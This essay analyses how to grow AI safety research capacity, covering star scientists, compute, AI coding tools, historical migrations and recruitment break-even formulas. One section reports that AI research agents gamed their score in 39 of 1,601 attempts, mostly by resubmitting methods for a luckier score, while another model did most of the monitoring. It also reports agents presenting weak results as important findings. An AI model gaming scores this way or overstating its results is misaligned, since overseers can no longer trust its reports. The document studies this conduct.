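The study started with 10,349 elite scientists, identified by funding, citations, patents and honours. It focused on 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. It matched their coauthors at American medical schools with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died, and compared the two groups before and after the death. The bereaved coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

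The average star had 47 such coauthors. If they all published the same amount, a loss of 5 to 8 per cent each would equal the output of 2.4 to 3.8 coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

The main cause seems to have been the loss of the star's ideas. Output fell most among coauthors who worked on similar topics and among those whose star had been heavily cited. The drop was no larger when the star had been well connected at the NIH, which counts against the theory that stars mainly help their friends get grants. Close and recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the others, and chance could explain the difference, so the loss of help on joint projects isn't the main explanation either.

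Azoulay and colleagues studied established faculty, so their estimate leaves out any effect a star has on junior researchers. It also measures the effect of losing a star completely. A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to METR can still share ideas with former colleagues, at least in public. If she instead joins a company that forbids her to discuss her work, they may lose nearly as much as if she had left research.

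Star scientists can also keep others out of their subfields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) followed the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published far less in those subfields, but people who had never worked with them published more. The paper's explanation is that outsiders hesitate to challenge a field's leader who is still alive.

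### Backing the best or looking for more of them

Unequal output can be a strong reason to give the best researchers whatever computing power and engineers they can use. In a hypothetical field where 60 of the 600 researchers produce half of the output, each of them produces nine times as much as each of the others. Making those 60 people 20 per cent more productive would raise total output by 10 per cent. If k is 1, the field would need 108 ordinary recruits to get the same increase.

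But the field would gain just as much from finding twelve more people like them. If one fellow in fifty turned out to be that good (also an invented figure), the field would need to train 600 fellows to find twelve. At MATS's rates of $15,000 per fellow for the stipend and $12,000 for computing, that would cost $16.2 million, before housing, mentors and research managers. The same money would give each of the existing 60 an extra $270,000. They would probably need that much again the following year, while the twelve newcomers might stay for a decade.

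Searching for new talent is more worthwhile the earlier a programme can recognise exceptional people, and current selection methods are not very good at that. Backing proven researchers works only if they can use more resources. The NIH grants that made little difference to most scientists' output did more for younger scientists, which suggests that established researchers often already have enough resources. A funder who expects dangerous AI within three years should probably still favour people with a track record, because a newcomer may need most of that time to build one.

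### Computing power and support staff

One estimate of how much computing power matters comes from work on AI companies. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that research and development at these companies speeds up by roughly

(researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45.

By this formula, doubling computing power would raise output by 37 per cent, and doubling how fast researchers work would raise it by 46 per cent. An organisation that could buy more of either at a constant price should spend 45 per cent of its research budget on computing, or about $164,000 a year for each researcher paid $200,000. The ratio of MATS's stipend to its computing allowance is almost exactly the same, though probably by coincidence.

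The exponents are a guess about companies trying to make AI more capable, and they must vary a lot within safety research. A lawyer drafting liability rules needs almost no computing power, while someone who studies deception in large models may need more than a non-profit can afford. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes one project that became harder to speed up when it moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. More computing power could shorten the experiments, but the researcher would still have to work out what the results meant.

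AI laboratories decide who gets access to their models, so money can't always buy it. An agreement like the one between Anthropic and METR can therefore make outside researchers more productive without anyone spending much.

Senior researchers also lose time to fundraising and hiring. The organisation that received 670 applications for one post would have needed 56 hours to spend five minutes on each. If five team leaders each spend a day and a half a week on such work, an operations manager who took over one day from each would free five days of research a week. That is as much time as a full-time hire would add, and it comes from people who are especially hard to recruit.

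Leaders can't delegate everything, because funders want to talk to the person who will run the project, and good operations managers are also scarce. Funders could save leaders some time without any new staff by giving two-year grants instead of one-year grants, which would halve the number of renewal applications. Engineers can free researchers' time by maintaining code that several projects share, though AI tools now do part of that work.

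### What AI tools do for programmers

Most measurements of AI tools concern programmers, whose work leaves a record. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

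Some of that increase had other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output, and with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month, their main estimate was a 46 per cent increase. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came gradually with use. Two other methods gave estimates of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

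The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company put no limit on spending on AI tools, which made it unusually well placed to benefit. The gain was much larger in newer code (44 per cent) than in code begun before 2022 (12 per cent, which could be chance). Safety researchers often write new code for each experiment, so their gain may be closer to the higher figure.

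Reviewing suffered because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, but that figure would not count defects nobody had noticed yet. In a research team, the reviewer is often the senior person whose time is already scarcest.

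The gains also shrink between writing code and releasing finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. With the latest autonomous tools, developers saved 180 per cent more code changes. According to MIT Sloan, they started only 50 per cent more projects and made only 30 per cent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

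Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI replaces the human part of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI and human effort can't replace each other at all. The standard formula for two inputs with this elasticity is

Y = (½C^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3),

where C is the work that AI does, H is the human work, both start at 1, and the equal weights are invented. If C rises to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent. If C rises without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent.

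Neither study assigned the tools at random, but METR has done so twice. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) then recruited 57 developers, who listed more than 800 tasks, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The ten developers from the first experiment took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both results are compatible with no effect.

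METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where it helped most.

### From code to findings

Even a large increase in code may bring only a modest increase in research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up anything else. In the simplest version of his model, research output per person then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, if computing power is unchanged, that increase makes the company's research only about 1.8 times as fast.

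The true figure could be lower, because AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first experiment, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate is very uncertain. After correcting for this and assuming AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets an increase of about 1.8 to 2.1 times per researcher. His own best guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

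Researchers also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which METR calls Cadillac tasks. One example from its own staff was a tool for diagramming how a project's tasks depended on one another. AI can save an enormous amount of time on such a task, but the project gains little.

A researcher studying whether a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test can use AI to write ten versions of the experiment in an afternoon. She still has to decide which version measures the behaviour she cares about, wait for the results, and check that a surprising one isn't caused by a bug. If she checks less carefully because she has ten results, she may end up knowing less even though she publishes more.

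There are some signs that AI research is being checked less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, but the typical rate was 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

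A research group could measure the defects in its own AI-generated work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies take random samples of AI-generated work, such as analyses of experimental data, and record each defect, how serious it was and how long it took to find. This would be harder for papers than for code, because experts may disagree about what counts as a defect.

### Measurements on safety researchers

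Only a few measurements cover safety researchers themselves, and most of these come from METR's staff. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

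METR treats these as rough upper limits because the language model usually estimated longer times than people did, and the records left out everything the staff did without the tool. One person reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that about three and a half would not have happened without AI. The person with the largest time savings usually ran more than two AI agents at once, which may be a better way of working or may just get more minor tasks done.

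METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median reported increase was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in the first experiment had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do.

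If AI tools raised safety researchers' productivity by 40 per cent, the low end of that survey, the gain in a field of 600 would equal 240 hires at k = 1 and about 370 at k = 0.7. Much of this gain has presumably already happened, because most researchers can buy the tools. At the software company, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer a month. The same spending on 600 safety researchers would cost $6.2 million a year, about the salaries of 31 people at $200,000. At k = 1, it would pay for itself if it raised output by just over 5 per cent.

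The same tools also help people who are making AI more capable. OpenAI accepts that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace as AI speeds up research. If the tools speed up both kinds of research equally, safety researchers will get more done each year but have fewer years to do it.

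## When the pool of researchers is not fixed

Someone who expects only a few more years of useful safety research may think that recruiting is pointless because nobody who starts training now would be ready in time. This is the fixed-pool argument, which starts from the fixed-pool assumption that the number of capable researchers does not change over the period considered. It also assumes that employers' budgets have already set the number of posts and that only humans can do the work. Under these assumptions, and leaving aside better tools and support, the field could produce more only by moving its present researchers into better jobs.

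The human part of the field cannot grow if either the number of people or the number of posts is fixed. To grow, the field needs both new people and new posts, or AI systems that can do research.

Treating the number of researchers as fixed is a fair approximation over one year but a bad one over seven. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 in 2018 and six times that by 2025, which is growth of about 29 per cent a year. Interest has grown faster still, since applications to MATS multiplied by two and a half in three cohorts. But a single year of 29 per cent growth would leave the field mostly as it was, and many of the newcomers would still be learning.

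### Paying geniuses to change field

It also depends on who counts as capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment non-profit, set a very high standard. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that funders could not just pay brilliant people from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work.

Such people usually made their names in fields where it is soon obvious whether a result is right, and they might do much worse without that feedback. He thought they probably wouldn't know what the real difficulties were or be able to tell good work from bad, and that the funders couldn't tell either. He also valued the ability to notice deadly problems before anyone else points them out, which he considered rare and did not know how to teach.

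Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people in their twenties had a better chance than a random person if they were interested and had done the reading. He also wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he believed that more than a handful of people could do the work, but that nobody knew how to find or train the others.

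One critic replied that no other field works like this. Nobody says a scientist must have discovered climate change for herself before she can help limit it. That seems right, but it doesn't address the worry about judging results, which also counts against reallocation. If funders can't tell good alignment work from bad, they are also guessing when they move existing researchers from one project to another.

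Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about people who would make basic advances, and much of the field's work is of another kind. The fellows who ran the owl experiment at Anthropic could see quite quickly whether the student model had picked up the teacher's preference. Physicists and engineers used to fast feedback may do well at experiments like that even if he is right about theory.

He was somewhat more hopeful about promising large payments to anyone who produced good work. A prize lets outsiders try without a funder having to pick them in advance. But only people who can afford to work unpaid can compete, and somebody still has to judge the entries.

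### What it costs scientists to change direction

Outsiders who could do AI safety research may not switch for the money the field can offer. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared how American scientists responded to NIH grants for work on particular topics and to ordinary grants, for which they choose their own. It took a substantial amount of extra money to get them to work on even slightly different topics.

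According to an abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called this a qualitatively small difference. A summary by ACSH, an American advocacy group, gives a much lower figure, with awards about 65 per cent larger than scientists might have got for carrying on as before. The two figures may refer to shifts of different sizes.

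ACSH reports that the grants increased publications by 16 to 24 per cent but did not improve their quality, and that many scientists returned to their main interests when the money ended. Myers concluded that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists pursued them.

AI safety can probably attract most of its recruits for less than Myers's prices. An established biologist has staff, equipment and a reputation tied to her subject, while a doctoral student or a software engineer has much less to give up. But a funder who wants senior professors should expect to pay something like those prices. If a professor comes for a three-year grant and leaves in the fourth year, the field loses her and whatever her students might have learned.

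Scientists who do change subject also tend to have less success with the new work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each paper departed from its author's earlier papers by comparing the journals they cited. If R₀ lists how often the earlier papers cited each journal, and R₁ does the same for the new paper, the distance is

1 − (R₀·R₁)/(|R₀||R₁|).

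The measure is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of them. A researcher who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally scores 0.5.

The data covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia (2025). The further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the harder their papers were to publish, the fewer citations those papers got, and the less likely they were to be among the most-cited 5 per cent. Patents showed a similar pattern. Hill and colleagues found this penalty in every kind of field and at every career stage, so neither seniority nor good funding removes it.

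The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to AI safety, because many scientists changed subject at once to work on an urgent problem. Their COVID-19 papers generally had more impact than their usual work because so many people wanted the information, but scientists from distant subjects had markedly less impact than those from nearby ones. A newcomer can therefore be worse than a specialist and still do more good than she would have in her old field. For example, if safety research were worth three times as much as her old work and she were half as effective at it, she would do one and a half times as much good.

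The pivot penalty may also be smaller than it looks. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of changing subject, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result. MATS cuts the research grade of applicants from distant fields by 40 per cent. The pivot data support some cut, but they can't show whether 40 per cent is right for a twelve-week fellowship.

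### Mathematicians who never became researchers

Some capable people never get into research in any field. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied the later careers of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. All contestants attempt the same problems, so their scores give a fair comparison of talent between countries.

Participants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 per cent less than equally talented participants from rich countries and got 56 per cent fewer citations, which works out to about a third fewer citations per paper. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that the world could produce new knowledge at least 10 per cent faster if science made full use of people like these.

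Perhaps the participants who didn't take doctorates in mathematics did something else useful. Agarwal and Gaule accept that they can't rule this out, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*. Participants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate in another discipline, but the difference was far too small to make up for the missing doctorates in mathematics.

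The supply of safety researchers depends on people's circumstances as well as their ability. A gifted mathematician in a poor country may never have heard of alignment theory, or may be unable to pay for a flight and a deposit in London before her stipend starts. A fellowship that advanced the money and dealt with the visa would add her to the supply, though mathematical talent doesn't guarantee good safety research. Remote programmes cost less, but Zurek suspects that they place fewer of their fellows in jobs.

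### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

New people add little if they only take posts from others, and two migrations to the United States show how much this can vary. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of a study of the migration. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compared American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose subjects didn't.

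The American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with that of the Soviet newcomers became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The total output of the Americans already there shrank, and the Soviet mathematicians' work made up the difference. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

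The chemists who fled Nazi Germany had a very different effect. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's 2014 summary.

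In case the émigrés had simply gone into fields that were already about to grow in America, Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and the result held up. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss according to what American industry would need, so growth in those fields is better evidence that the émigrés caused it. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Moser and colleagues explain that patents are a reasonable measure here because chemical inventions are easy to patent, whereas émigré physicists often did classified work that hardly shows up in patent records.

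The difference most likely arose because American chemistry could expand while academic mathematics could not. Firms as well as universities employed chemists, and a useful invention could earn the money to hire more. Mathematicians mostly depended on university posts, and universities did not add posts just because good foreigners had applied. The growth in chemistry came from new researchers entering the émigrés' fields, so it depended on jobs being available for them.

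This explanation rests on only two cases, and the studies measured different things. Some of the new chemists may have left other branches of chemistry, in which case the 31 per cent overstates the gain to chemistry as a whole. This matters less for AI safety, because the aim is to draw people away from other fields.

A small formula shows how much displacement matters. Suppose that a newcomer produces a, and that the person who would otherwise have had her post would have produced b but now leaves the field. Let s be the probability that the newcomer's arrival leads to an extra post, so that both can stay. The field's expected gain is

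a − (1 − s)b.

Suppose a newcomer would produce 100 units of output and the other candidate for the post would produce 90. Hiring the newcomer adds 10 units if the number of posts is fixed, 55 on average if an extra post appears half of the time, and 100 if one always does.

If a post would have stayed empty, b is zero and the field keeps everything the newcomer produces. This applies to METR's unfilled research posts and to many senior jobs. Junior posts with several good applicants are more like American mathematics in the 1990s, particularly at a laboratory with a headcount limit. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a rejected applicant takes a job making AI more capable.

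How much a newcomer adds also depends on how many others in the field do similar work. Most MATS applicants want to do empirical research, so an additional one will often take a place that someone similar would have filled. A newcomer who knows European law or information security competes with fewer people, and she may create jobs if a funder pays her to start an organisation.

### AI systems as researchers

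The last premise is that only humans do the research. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human. According to Transformer, AI companies have now effectively accepted that they will have to hand safety work to AI systems once those systems start to improve themselves. An AI system that can run a project alone adds labour, unlike a coding tool, which helps an existing researcher work faster.

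Anthropic has tried using AI agents as safety researchers on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattering the user and making claims that a source did not support.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read what the others had tried, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent began again.

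The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the new model achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would get a score of 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so they could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

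Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers cost $150 an hour, while each agent used about $4 worth of Claude an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one person's eight-hour day, not counting the graphics processors.

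The comparison favored the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it included some luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so almost any working method would have beaten them. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and think that researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

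More surprisingly, 30 runs that began from a human's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that, for faults like these, experienced researchers needn't spend time telling agents what to try first. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same literature, most of it presumably written by humans.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods.

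### Where the agents failed

Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on the model the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

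The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents suggested directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small datasets that they made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

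The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and none recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of designing a better study. Some first-year students do the same, though most grow out of it.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

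More recent results point the same way. For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), scientists proposed follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. AI agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up, but none of it met the conditions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026), which studied the creation of benchmarks, reports that agents still get their best results when they work with human researchers. The humans contributed most in coming up with ideas.

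That can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that human ideas made no difference, because the Anthropic agents started with benchmarks that humans had chosen and checked. Designing a benchmark means deciding what to measure, and agents still need people for that part of research. Once they have a reliable measure, they can try hundreds of ways to improve their results on it.

AI labour could therefore reduce the need for iterators while making people who can design and judge research scarcer. The Anthropic agents proposed 1,601 methods. A person who spent half an hour checking each one would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The short papers were meant to let people check the methods, but Claude did most of the checking.

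Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The true total could be higher than 39, because Opus 4.8 did both the research and most of the monitoring, and it may not have recognised some of the cheating.

Honest mistakes could be harder to deal with. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues describe a case in which AI systems don't sabotage anything and the research looks convincing, but it contains systematic errors that neither humans nor the AI systems notice. A laboratory would then train a more powerful model, wrongly believing it knew how to make the model safe. They think this is likely because alignment includes many vague questions whose answers humans judge poorly. More automated research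 would make the problem worse if it increased people's confidence faster than their understanding.

Slow experiments are another obstacle. Half an hour of training is enough to see whether a small model flatters its user, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent has been working for days. If each experiment took two days, five agents would need 60 days to get through 150 methods. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

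*ReSI* (2026) already builds on the Anthropic system. It uses automated experiments to find safety training suited to a particular model and its weaknesses, then repeats the process on the improved model. Each change has to pass a fixed test meant to prevent gains on one goal from causing losses on another. The method again works only for faults that somebody knows how to measure.

### How long a newcomer takes to pay back

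Since the field can gain people, the remaining question is whether it can gain them in time. Suppose that a newcomer takes up a quarter of a senior researcher's time for two years, after allowing for anything she produces, and from then on does half as much research as a senior. These numbers are invented. Her training costs half a year of senior work, and she makes that up in her third year, so the field breaks even after three years. If training takes T years and a share c of a senior's time, and she then adds b a year, the break-even point is

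T(1 + c/b)

years after she starts.

Compare this with moving an existing senior into a job that suits her better. Suppose that the move costs a tenth of a year's work and raises her output by a fifth. The table gives the total gain in years of senior work, depending on how long the research goes on being useful:

| Years of useful research left | Train a newcomer | Move a senior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
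| 2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| 10 | +3.5 | +1.9 |

Moving the senior researcher is better if fewer than about 4.7 years are left, and training is better if more are left. An organisation can do both unless they need the same person's time.

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. In November 2026, Zvi wrote that if trends continued, superhuman AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. He had earlier quoted Anthropic's share prospectus in *AI #193*, in which the company warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

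One way to handle the uncertainty is to assume that research has the same chance h of losing its value in every year. The probability that it is still useful after t years is then e^(−ht), and adding up the newcomer's costs and benefits over time gives an expected gain of

[(b + c)e^(−hT) − c]/h.

With the same invented numbers, this is positive if the average time left, 1/h, is more than 1.8 years. The threshold is below three years because the average includes cases in which research stays useful for well over three years, and the newcomer's gains in those cases make up for the losses in the short ones. Those losses are never more than half a year's work.

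The median respondent to February's summit survey gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do most jobs by 2033, about seven years away. If research loses its value at that point, the formula gives an expected gain of 3.7 years of senior work for each newcomer, assuming none of them leave the field. If newcomers leave at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the gain falls to 1.3 years.

Even with these figures, someone might prefer to move existing staff, because research could matter more if little time is left. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in one year or in ten. If a year's work is worth the same in both cases, training gives the larger average gain. If a year's work is worth more than about 4.6 times as much in the one-year case, moving the senior researcher does. So people who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about recruitment, because they have different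 views on when research does the most good.

Advanced AI also might not make human researchers useless. If AI systems run the experiments but people still have to decide what to measure, someone who finishes her training in 2028 might start work when her judgement is most valuable. Her training would be wasted if AI systems could also decide what to measure.

By this calculation, people who need little training are better recruits. Under the same assumptions, an experienced machine-learning engineer who needed only six months of supervision would make up for that supervision after nine months. Someone who expects advanced AI in two years could reasonably recruit the engineer and turn away a talented undergraduate.

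Treating the pool as unlimited is the opposite error, because not every extra place on a course gives the field another researcher. Some trainees never find a safety job, and others take one that an equally good person would have filled. If only a quarter of trainees add to the field, the average trainee adds an eighth of a senior researcher's yearly output instead of half, and the field breaks even after six years instead of three.
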